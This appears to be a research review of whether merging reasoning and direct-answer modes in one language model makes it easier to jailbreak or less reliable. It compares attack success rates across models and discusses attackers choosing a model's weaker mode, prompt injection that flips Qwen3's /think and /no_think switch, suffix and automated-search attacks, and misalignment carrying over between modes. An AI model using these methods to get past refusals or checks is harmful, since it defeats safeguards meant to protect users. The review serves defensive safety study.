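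But single-mode models did just as badly. The three most vulnerable families were Seed-OSS, which is dual-mode; the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which only reason; and Mistral's 2023 model, which only answers directly. The three safest were GPT-OSS; Qwen3-Next, which comes as separate instruct and thinking models; and Google's Gemma 3, which the study tested as an instruct model. Knowing only whether a model was dual-mode would not have helped much in predicting its place in this ranking.

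### Reasoning models that were never merged

Another approach is to compare pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models that were trained separately after base training. If the reasoning model in a pair is also less safe, merging can't be the reason.

Mistral's Ministral-3-14B is one such pair. The Huawei study found the instruct version consistently safer than the reasoning version, even under the attacks where thinking protected most other models. None of the other twelve families showed this pattern, so Ministral is a clear but extreme case.

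Latif and colleagues examined a better-documented pair, the Instruct and Think versions of the open model family OLMo 3. Both versions were trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base. The researchers used one judge for all the models and counted only final answers. OLMo 3's developers also published the intermediate versions, so readers can see when the difference appeared.

| Training stage | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
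|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| Final version | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Think was less safe on both sets of harmful requests, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. They existed after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, and had narrowed by the final version. At least in this family, the fine-tuning examples the developers chose seem to matter more than the reinforcement learning.

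The two versions had different data and objectives, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, just as the Qwen comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging. The OLMo 3 developers also made five other versions by applying reinforcement learning to the base model on different kinds of task. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the version trained on following instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks, a higher rate than the base model's. The choice of tasks changed the unsafe rate by up to 45 points, so an unknown difference in training data could easily hide or imitate an effect of merging.

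Latif and colleagues used the same judge on four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, which allows a rough comparison between merged and separate models. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe answers by 5.7 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 9.1 for the 1.7-billion one, 2.5 for the 4-billion one and 1.7 for the 8-billion one, though the last increase could be chance. The separate OLMo models, which are close in size to Qwen3-8B, differed by about 4 to 6 points. Qwen3-8B therefore has the smaller gap, while we would expect it to have the larger one if merging widened the gap between direct and reasoned answers. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers one family of merged models and one of separate models. A merged model could also be equally weaker in both modes, which would not show up in a comparison of gaps.

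In two other cases, reasoning training made a model that already refused harmful requests less safe. The reasoning model VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe answers 16.6% of the time in one test, compared with 12.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model it came from. In the Huawei study, attacks that added text to the end of AdvBench prompts succeeded 7.9% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 58.6% of the time after DeepSeek distilled R1 into it. Neither developer was trying to preserve a separate mode for direct answers.

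### A mixed picture across seven kinds of attack

Reasoning models aren't weaker against everything. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three similar models that answer directly, using 35 automated tests (probes) in seven categories.

| Kind of attack | Probes | Instruct models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a working prompt | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
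| Attack text added to the end | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Injected instructions | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Harmful web scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| All probes | 35 | 45.5% | 42.5% |

The reasoning models were slightly safer overall, but this depends on how the categories are weighted. Almost half the probes are role-play, while the two attacks that hurt the reasoning models most have only one probe each. When all seven categories are weighted equally, the order reverses, with 44.4% for the instruct models and 45.1% for the reasoning models. The average is therefore of little use, and the differences between categories are more informative. The reasoning models were better at recognising openly malicious requests for code and at ignoring injected instructions, but worse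 against attacks that keep adjusting a prompt until it works.

The best-matched pair is DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which have the same number of parameters and came out about a month apart. The automated search succeeded 3.7% of the time on V3 and 81.5% on R1. These percentages imply only 27 responses per model, but a difference between 1 and 22 successes is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model had a second mode when the researchers tested them, so R1's weakness arose without merging.

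The other two pairs are less closely matched. For Qwen, the researchers compared QwQ-32B with a model specialized for coding. For Llama, they compared Meta's 70-billion-parameter instruct model with Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model that NVIDIA had modified.

Llama-Nemotron is the only dual-mode model among the three reasoning variants. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) cites it as an example of training a model both with and without reasoning. It did best on the two attacks where the others did worst. The automated search succeeded on it 25.9% of the time, compared with 81.5% for both R1 and QwQ, and the added text never succeeded, compared with 47.4% for R1 and 42.3% for QwQ. It did worst of the three on role-play, failing 65.9% of the time while the others failed 26–31%, but Meta's model in the Llama pair was already failing 59.6% of the time, so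 Llama-Nemotron probably inherited most of that weakness. One model can't show that merging helps, but this result counts against the idea that a merged model must inherit every weakness of a pure reasoning model and add some of its own.

### Reliability on office tasks

Merging could also make a model less dependable at ordinary work. The best-known evidence comes from *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025), which introduces the KAMI benchmark. KAMI requires a model to use tools to find files, extract text, analyse spreadsheets and query databases. It has 19 task templates, each filled in with 30 sets of random values, and Roig ran the whole test eight times on most models.

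| Parameters | Qwen2.5, instruct | Original Qwen3, non-thinking | Original Qwen3, thinking | Qwen3 instruct successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | – | 37.8% | 50.5% | 59.9% |
| 7–8 billion | 41.6% | 49.1% | 62.5% | – |
| 14 billion | 66.6% | 58.7% | 69.1% | – |
| 30 billion (mixture of experts) | – | 58.1% | 72.7% | 69.6% |
| 32 billion | 55.9% | 61.6% | 67.6% | – |
| 72 billion | 71.1% | – | – | – |
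| 235 billion (mixture of experts) | – | 67.7% | – | 88.4% |

Roig concludes that the original Qwen3 models severely underperformed, and notes that even the largest one, with thinking off, scored below Qwen2.5-72B. This was a fair complaint at the time, because Alibaba's published benchmarks had shown much smaller Qwen3 models beating Qwen2.5-72B. But it is weaker evidence about merging, because among models of similar size, Qwen3 with thinking off beat Qwen2.5 at 8 and 32 billion parameters and lost only at 14 billion. With thinking on, it beat Qwen2.5 at all three sizes. The choice of size can also decide which generation looks better, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beat the 32-billion-parameter one by almost 11 points.

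The instruct successors are stronger evidence that merging weakened direct answers. They scored 11.5 to 22 points higher than the original models' non-thinking mode at all three sizes where both were tested. But as with safety, the difference could also come from other improvements Alibaba had made to its training by then.

Longer answers might also explain some of the gain. The 30-billion-parameter successor used 731 tokens per task, compared with 448 for the original's non-thinking mode, and may have been writing out more of its working. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 4-billion-parameter successor gained 22 points while using slightly fewer tokens than the original.

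The original models' failures were also concentrated in particular tasks. Qwen3-14B got 1 of 720 spreadsheet tasks right with thinking off and 335 with thinking on. On one of the database tasks, however, it was right all 240 times with thinking off and 220 times with thinking on. A general loss of ability from merging would probably affect tasks more evenly. These results look more like a tendency to approach certain tasks the wrong way.

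An experiment with hints supports this reading. On another database task, Qwen3-4B with thinking off averaged 1 correct answer out of 30. When Roig told the model to look at the database's structure first and gave one column a clearer name, its average rose to 26. A developer could teach either a single-mode or a dual-mode model to check the structure first by adding suitable examples.

The results include none of Alibaba's thinking-only successors, so half of the comparison is missing. The original Qwen3-30B-A3B in thinking mode scored 3 points higher than the instruct successor but used seven times as many tokens. This compares reasoning with direct answers rather than merged weights with separate ones.

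The recovery isn't universal either. On a separate test of customer-service tasks in telecoms, the instruct successor to Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 10% and came last of the 18 model settings Roig quotes, while the original in thinking mode scored 26%. The largest model improved on that test, from 27% to 33%. KAMI's published margins of error are narrow, at one or two points for most models, but they only cover repeated runs of the same 19 templates, not performance on other work.

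### Holding to a correct answer

A model can also be unreliable because it gives up right answers when a user objects. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions and challenged each correct answer eight times, for example by claiming that most people disagreed. Eight of the nine models they class as reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an instruct model, on a measure that penalises a model more for giving in early.

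The group included both dual-mode and single-mode models, and whether a model was merged doesn't predict its accuracy. Claude 4.5, which has both modes, averaged 86.3% accuracy after the challenges, the lowest in the group. DeepSeek-R1, which only reasons, was next lowest at 89.9%. Qwen-3 scored 95.0% and GPT-OSS-120B 98.5%. These models come from different companies and have little in common, so the results provide almost no evidence about the effect of merging. They do add to the evidence that reasoning can help with one kind of robustness while harming another.

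### A controlled test with safety classifiers

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the experiment that best isolates the effect of merging. They trained small classifiers that label the user's request and the assistant's response in a conversation as harmful or harmless. Companies use these classifiers alongside a chatbot to catch what its own training misses.

The researchers trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using one set of labelled conversations. They trained one version to give its labels immediately and another to write a reasoning trace first. For the dual-mode version, they split the examples at random, half with traces and half without, and put a marker before each one to indicate the mode. The random split prevented the model from guessing the mode from the subject.

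They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful items the classifier catches and the share of flagged items that are harmful. If a classifier catches 80% of harmful items, and 90% of the items it flags are harmful, its F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 0.847. They repeated the main tests with Google's Gemma-3-4B as the base model.

| Classifier | Llama, standard tests | Llama, custom policies | Gemma, standard tests | Gemma, custom policies |
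|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on direct labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.807 | 0.831 |
| Dual-mode, without reasoning | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.816 | 0.831 |
| Trained on reasoning only | 0.841 | 0.878 | 0.830 | 0.834 |
| Dual-mode, with reasoning | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.830 | 0.835 |

On the standard tests, the dual-mode classifiers did at least as well as the single-mode ones in both modes, and slightly better without reasoning, by a reported 1–3%. The dual-mode model was trained on only half as many direct labels as the model trained only on those labels, so training on the reasoning traces must have helped it label conversations directly.

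Most of the average gain for Llama came from two tests. F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.796 on OpenAI's moderation set and from 0.879 to 0.925 on a set of responses from XSTest. On the two tests closest to the training data, the dual-mode model's direct labels were no better than before.

The only sign that merging the modes hurts performance is in the custom policies, where the rules differ from those in training. For instance, a game company might allow insults that its classifier has learned to flag. With reasoning on, the dual-mode Llama classifier scored 0.868 and the reasoning-only one 0.878. Repeated runs of these classifiers varied by about that much, and the Gemma version showed no loss, so the difference may well be noise.

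One part of the custom tests involves injected instructions, which is relevant to the second kind of robustness. Merging did no damage here either. With direct labels, the Gemma classifier improved from 0.826 to 0.918 when trained in both modes, and the Llama classifier stayed at about 0.92.

### Why a classifier is only partial evidence

Because the experiment tested a classifier, it can't show whether merging the two modes upsets the balance between helpfulness and safety that makes a chat model refuse. A chat model is trained both to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests, and many attacks work by strengthening its tendency to help. A classifier doesn't have to choose between helping and refusing, because it only labels text, including attacks written for chatbots.

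The two modes also have more in common in a classifier than in a chat model. Both lead to the same short label, and the training traces always support the correct one because DeepSeek-R1 was given it before writing them. A chat model may learn to reason from mathematics problems and to refuse from a separate set of short replies, so the two behaviors could conflict more easily.

The length of the reasoning traces also matters. Sreedhar and colleagues' traces averaged about 300 tokens, and cutting them to a single sentence hardly affected the standard scores. Chat models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that long traces cause interference by dominating the training. If so, a classifier trained on short traces would have little interference.

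Halving the data also did unusually little harm in this experiment. The researchers found that 5,000 reasoning examples worked about as well as the full set, so a dual-mode classifier could train on half as many examples in each mode with almost no loss in performance. A chat model that still improves with every extra safety example might lose more.

### How well each comparison isolates merging

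The table orders the comparisons from the best controlled to the worst.

| Comparison | What differs besides merging | Result for the merged models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers trained in one or both modes | Number of examples in each mode | No clear loss, small gain without reasoning |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B and its thinking-only successor | All post-training, three months of development | Much less safe |
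| Qwen3 with thinking off and its instruct successors on KAMI | All post-training, length of answers | 11.5 to 22 points worse |
| Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's reasoning version | Developer, training data | Less safe in one attack, about equal in the other |
| Dual-mode and single-mode models from different developers | Almost everything | No consistent pattern |

The never-merged pairs don't belong in this ranking because they can't show an effect of merging. Comparing them tests the competing explanation, that reasoning training weakens refusals by itself, and the results mostly support it. That explanation matters most for the second row. An original Qwen3 model that is unsafe when thinking could have the same weakness as OLMo 3 Think, and Alibaba could have reduced it in the successor with better safety data.

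The evidence about chat models is thus poorly controlled, and the only well-controlled evidence comes from a task unlike chat. The three matched models that Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics have the right design to close this gap, but attacking them now would reveal little because none had much training to refuse anything. A useful test would first train all three on the same safety examples, with reasoning traces for thinking mode and without them for non-thinking mode.

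## The argument that merging adds vulnerabilities

No controlled comparison yet shows whether merging makes a chat model easier to attack. The case that it does therefore rests partly on an argument about how dual-mode models work, which has five premises:

1. Because the modes share weights, training one can erode safe behaviour in the other.
2. Bad behaviour that a model learns in one mode also appears in the other.
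3. An attacker can choose whichever mode is weaker.
4. Text that the model reads may change its mode.
5. Every extra setting adds combinations that nobody has tested.

Several of the argument's premises would still apply if a developer offered the same two behaviours as separate models, so those premises do not count against merging.

### Training that wears away refusals

Training one mode can change the other. Wang and colleagues showed this for the length of direct answers, but they did not test refusals.

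The closest evidence on refusals comes from *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics, including two dual-mode models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-4.1 then rated the models' responses to 300 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The table shows how the share of harmful responses changed, in percentage points, for three of the models.

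| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mistral-7B (direct answers only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, no reasoning steps | +12.2 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| MATH500 | +10.5 | −2.4 | +2.5 |
| GSM8K school problems | +8.7 | about 0 | +11.3 |
| GSM8K, longer traces without shortcuts | −5.7 | −2.1 | +0.3 |
| GSM8K, longer traces with shortcuts | +22.2 | +21.1 | +7.7 |

The "shortcuts" in the last two rows are habits such as looking for quick confirmation of a first guess or settling for part of the task. The researchers used another model to add these habits to the traces or remove them.

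Qwen3-4B gave more harmful responses after training on any of the three ordinary sets. Yan and colleagues also examined its internal activity in non-thinking mode, where refusing and complying normally produce clearly different signals, and report that training on reasoning blurred the difference. This comes close to showing that training on reasoning interferes with refusals in non-thinking mode, but the figures for harmful responses aren't split by mode, so they don't show whether that mode complied more often.

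Reasoning may not be what damaged Qwen3-4B. Of the three ordinary sets, arithmetic raised its harmful share most, though it contains no reasoning steps. Averaged over all eight models, however, the harmful share rose by about 5 points after GSM8K and only about 1 after arithmetic. When the researchers had the models only copy information from the text of the problems, the harmful share barely changed.

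The paper also suggests that some neurons (individual units in the network) seem to serve both refusal and mathematics, so training that improves one could damage the other. When the researchers switched off the neurons most associated with refusing, harmful responses rose by 13.3 points on average and accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2 points. Switching off random neurons lowered harmful responses by 2.2 points and accuracy in mathematics by 7.3.

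The score for this competition is 2sm / (s + m), where s is how much the activity linked to safety shrinks during training and m is how much the activity linked to mathematics grows. The score is high only when both changes are large. If s is 0.2 and m is 0.3, the score is 0.24, but if s is zero, the score is zero however much m grows. Over eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B's training, the score had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in harmful responses. For Phi3.5-Mini the correlation was only 0.30, so the explanation doesn't fit every model equally well.

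However, these effects can occur without a second mode. Mistral-7B only answers directly, and training on GSM8K weakened its refusals more than Qwen3-4B's. Further training without safety examples can weaken refusals in any model, and the choice of data can reverse the effect, as it did when Qwen3-4B became safer after training on traces without shortcuts. These experiments also differ from the training of models such as A.X K2, for which SK Telecom mixed safety examples into both modes. In the safety classifiers that Sreedhar and colleagues trained, sharing weights between modes caused no clear loss.

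Merging does change how far any damage reaches. If a developer trains a copy of an instruct model to reason and the copy becomes worse at refusing, the original is unharmed and can still serve direct answers. With a merged model, the developer has no unharmed original to use for direct answers. This makes the premise plausible, but it is still unproven for refusals.

### Bad behaviour carries over, and so does good

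Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Thought Crime*, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether it carries over from one mode to the other. They fine-tuned reasoning models on harmful behaviour with reasoning turned off, then turned it back on for the tests. The models still misbehaved, including on subjects far from the training data.

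This is direct evidence that bad behaviour can carry over from direct answers to reasoned ones. In practice, this may happen by accident. Suppose a company downloads a dual-mode model, fine-tunes it on direct answers from its own customer service, and tests it only with thinking off. If the fine-tuning data is bad, thinking mode could get worse without the company noticing. With two separate models, fine-tuning the instruct model would not change the reasoning model.

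*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reports that models distilled on reasoning traces became less safe whether or not they reasoned before answering. This is weaker evidence that merging adds vulnerabilities, because developers had not trained most of these models to answer without reasoning first.

But if shared weights carry bad behaviour from one mode to the other, they should carry good behaviour too. A result from the DuoAlign experiments suggests this happens. Wang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3.5-4B on thinking responses only. They scored each mode by the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests it handled safely and the share of harmless requests it didn't refuse. Non-thinking mode scored 74.4 before training. Afterwards, the weaker of the two modes scored 78.3, so non-thinking mode must have gained at least 3.9 points without being trained directly.

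Fewer refusals of harmless requests could account for part of that gain. But non-thinking mode started with about 35% unsafe answers and 13% unnecessary refusals. To reach 78.3 with no improvement in safety, it would have had to cut those refusals to under 2%. Some of the safety training therefore probably carried over, but not all of it, since training both modes raised the weaker mode's score to 83.0.

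How much carries over between the modes may depend on whether they refuse in the same way, and the evidence is mixed. Ri and colleagues could largely predict a refusal from the model's state at the start of its trace. They connect this with earlier findings that refusals in instruct models often depend on the first few tokens, which suggests a shared mechanism.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that removing a single direction from a model's internal activity, which can weaken refusals in instruct models, worked less reliably in four reasoning models and damaged their other abilities. Yan and colleagues also found that in Qwen3-4B's non-thinking mode, some attention heads, which select what to read from earlier text, focus on the empty thinking block. Disabling those heads weakens the refusal signal. In thinking mode, a reasoning trace fills that block, so this part of the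 mechanism can't work in quite the same way.

Carry-over is therefore a reason to be cautious when fine-tuning a merged model, but not a reason to expect merged models to be less safe on average. The effect depends on whether the training that carries over improves or weakens safety.

### An attacker picks the weaker mode

A model with one safe mode and one unsafe mode gives little protection if the attacker can choose the mode. Wang and colleagues compare this with worst-group robustness, which judges a system by the group of cases it handles worst, and their dual-mode safe rate follows the same principle.

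The choice of mode can matter a great deal. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave harmful responses to 30.2% of HarmBench requests in thinking mode and 4.5% in non-thinking mode. Gao and colleagues found that the weaker mode changes with model size, but an attacker doesn't need to know in advance which one it is, because they can try both.

Yet a company that sells an instruct model and a reasoning model side by side gives the attacker the same choice as a dual-mode model does. If the reasoning model is weaker, the attacker can send the request there. Trying both could even be slightly more useful with separate models. The two modes of Qwen3.5-4B tend to fail on the same requests, and two separately trained models might share fewer failures, although a request that is hard for one is probably hard for the other too.

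Merging adds a risk of this kind only when the developer would otherwise have withheld one of the behaviours. On a hosted service, the developer can still do that by fixing the mode on the server. This is harder with downloadable weights, because releasing a merged model releases both modes, whatever the documentation recommends. With separate models, the developer could release only the instruct model.

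Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is a borderline case because only the hosted version has a non-thinking mode. Qwen's example code for the downloadable version has a comment beside the thinking flag warning that it "should not be turned off", but an attacker who controls the software can ignore this warning. Qwen doesn't say whether the downloadable weights had any training in direct answers, so it is unclear whether forcing the model to answer directly would expose a withheld mode or just an untrained one.

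### Text that changes the mode

Attackers could exploit the mode switch itself. Olejnik's security analysis, *Prompt Injection and Mode Drift in Qwen3*, reports that text in a message can change Qwen3's mode and that the change can persist into later turns. Applications that rely on the model's reasoning for some check could then lose that reasoning without their developers noticing.

The argument that merging adds vulnerabilities follows from Qwen3's /think and /no_think flags, which let incoming text turn thinking on or off. According to the model card that NVIDIA reproduces, the flags work only while thinking is enabled in the template, so a developer who wants direct answers can disable thinking there. A developer who wants thinking has no equivalent setting and must filter the flags out of incoming text.

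The consequences also depend on whether the attacker turns thinking on or off. Qwen3 is usually better at refusing harmful requests with thinking off, so turning it off would often make the model harder to misuse. Doing so could still make the model less accurate or, in the larger mixture-of-experts models, worse at ignoring stray instructions.

Olejnik advises developers to put the control in the configuration, where users' text can't reach it. Later Qwen models have moved in that direction. According to its model card, Qwen3.5-9B "does not officially support the soft switch of Qwen3", and developers should set the mode with a parameter in the request. The example code for Qwen3.8-27B also sets thinking and effort through parameters. The word "officially" leaves open whether Qwen3.5 still reacts to the old flags. A tester could check by sending them and counting how often the model skips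 its trace.

The problem may return in models that decide for themselves when to think, because that decision must depend on their input. But letting a model decide can improve its accuracy. When Ning and colleagues used a prompt that let Qwen3.5-9B choose how much to reason, its accuracy averaged 47.6% over five benchmarks, compared with 40.9% when it always thought and 42.4% when it never did. A developer who fixed the mode for security would lose that gain.

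Separate models avoid the problem if the developer's software specifies the model in each request, but not if a router chooses the model based on the message, since misleading text could influence the router too. The weakness comes from letting untrusted text select the behaviour, which can happen whether or not the models are merged.

### Counting the combinations

A model with an on-off switch for thinking has two settings to test. Qwen3.8-27B has four, because thinking can be off or at low, medium or extra-high effort. It also has a flag that keeps reasoning from earlier turns, which brings the total to as many as eight. If a user can change only the mode and effort before each reply, a conversation with five replies has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of these settings.

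Testers can only sample a few of the settings that a numeric thinking budget allows. Ning and colleagues describe these budgets as a continuous range from zero to some maximum, and a model that accepted any whole number of tokens up to 32,000 would have 32,001 settings.

Testers have to try each attack in every setting. With the 56 rewording techniques in the Huawei study, four settings give 224 combinations before anyone varies the requests. Varying the sampling values multiplies that number again. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-9B recommends four sets of these values, one for each of two kinds of task in each mode. It gives two different versions of the set for reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode, so a tester who wants to follow the card exactly has to guess which is right.

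Research teams do run tests on this scale, but they take a lot of work. Ning and colleagues needed 527 experimental runs to compare ways of choosing the mode in six models on five benchmarks, and they measured only accuracy and token use. It is unclear how many settings developers cover in their own safety tests.

An untested setting isn't necessarily unsafe, but testing only low and high effort isn't enough to show that medium effort is safe, because its behavior may not fall between the two. In the team task in *Sanzaru*, a limited thinking budget caused more wrong actions than no thinking at all. Which setting is safer can also depend on the kind of attack, as it did for Qwen3 in the Huawei study.

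Defences also need testing in each mode. When Wang and colleagues applied the three defences that need no training to their three vision-language models, the gap between the modes widened in six of the nine cases.

Splitting the model would hardly reduce the number of settings to test, though. An instruct model and a separate reasoning model with three effort levels also have four settings between them, and users can change models during a conversation. Merging does have a real but small disadvantage when the developer updates a model. Retraining a merged model makes all four test results out of date, while retraining the separate reasoning model affects only three.

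### Merging by combining weights

Another argument compares joint training with combining the weights of two finished models, as SK Telecom did for A.X K1. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that the merged model inherits unsafe behaviour along with expertise. As a remedy, they generated examples of both safety and the desired skill, and used them to choose how to combine the models. They attribute the safety losses to methods that ignored safety during merging, not to merging itself.

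Later work supports that reading, because the result of a merge depends largely on what the developer mixes in. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruct models with their base models, which have had no safety training, and scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base models' level. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merged fine-tuned models with their safer earlier versions and recovered some of the safety lost in fine-tuning.

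The most relevant case is *ReasonAny*, in which Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned for safety. Lower is better in the last two columns of the table.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Harmfulness score | HarmBench attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned model | 69.4% | 13.3% | 1.18 | 8% |
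| Reasoning model | 87.2% | 60.0% | 1.91 | 46% |
| Plain average of the weights | 50.4% | 0.0% | 2.08 | 31% |
| DARE, an earlier merging method | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.54 | 0% |
| ReasonAny | 86.3% | 33.3% | 1.19 | 8% |

Plain averaging produced a model that was worse at mathematics than either parent and, by the harmfulness score, also less safe. DARE's perfect HarmBench result is misleading because the model had collapsed and its output was too incoherent to count as harmful.

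ReasonAny kept the safety-tuned model's scores by combining only selected weights. Yang and colleagues measured each weight's sensitivity, or how much a small change to it would affect the loss. They found that safety depended on highly sensitive weights and reasoning on insensitive ones. ReasonAny starts from the base model and adds the changes that safety training made to the most sensitive 5% of weights and the changes that reasoning training made to the least sensitive 5%. Any weight in both groups stays at its base value.

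Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in the safety-tuned model and 0.45 in the reasoning model. Plain averaging sets it to 0.525, which dilutes the safety change. If the weight is on the safety list only, ReasonAny keeps it at 0.60.

The merged model was much worse than the reasoning model at the hardest reasoning, scoring 33.3% on AIME compared with 60.0%. The paper reports a harmfulness score of 1.19 for ReasonAny in its main results but 0.84 for what appears to be the same model in another table, and doesn't explain the difference. The merged model has no mode switch, so the experiment shows that safety and much of the reasoning can fit in one set of weights, but it doesn't show that two modes can be equally safe.

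Plain averaging can also work. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) combined direct and thinking versions of Qwen3 models and saw no collapse. One 4-billion-parameter mixture, with 80% of the weight on the thinking model, was more accurate than the thinking model and used fewer tokens. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) found something that may explain this: an instruct model and a thinking model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. They therefore point in almost the same direction, although two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of their length. These results concern accuracy and length, so they don't show what happens to refusals.

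The comparison applies only partly to joint training. Averaging combines weights without checking how the resulting model responds. In joint training, the developer computes the loss on examples from both modes, so later steps can repair damage that one mode's examples do to the other, but only in behavior the examples cover. If the training mixture has no harmful requests in thinking mode, the loss doesn't measure whether the model's refusals in that mode get worse.

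Hammoud and colleagues' remedy of adding safety data to the merging process is therefore the part of their work most relevant to developers who train both modes together. Their warning applies most directly to A.X K1, though SK Telecom trained it further after the averaging. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3.5 Super learned from the outputs of several teachers, so neither form of the argument fits them exactly.

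### Which premises concern merging itself

Erosion and carry-over are the two premises specific to merging, because both depend on shared weights. A developer could avoid both problems by training separate models, but only if neither model was initialized from the other or trained on its outputs. An instruct model distilled from a merged teacher could inherit the teacher's weaknesses.

Offering two modes lets an attacker choose between them and increases the number of settings, whether or not one model provides both. Merging makes these problems slightly worse, because it makes a mode harder to withhold from downloadable weights and means developers must test both modes after every update. The risk that text changes the mode comes from the design of the switch, and a developer can remove most of that risk without separating the models.

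The premises also can't all be fully true at once. If everything a model learned in one mode carried over to the other, the modes would be equally safe and an attacker would gain nothing by choosing between them. But training one mode can damage the other only if some learning carries over. In Qwen3.5-4B, whose modes gave different safety outcomes on 29% of the hard requests, learning carries over partially. An attacker can exploit the differences between the modes of such a model, and bad fine-tuning in one mode can still harm the other.
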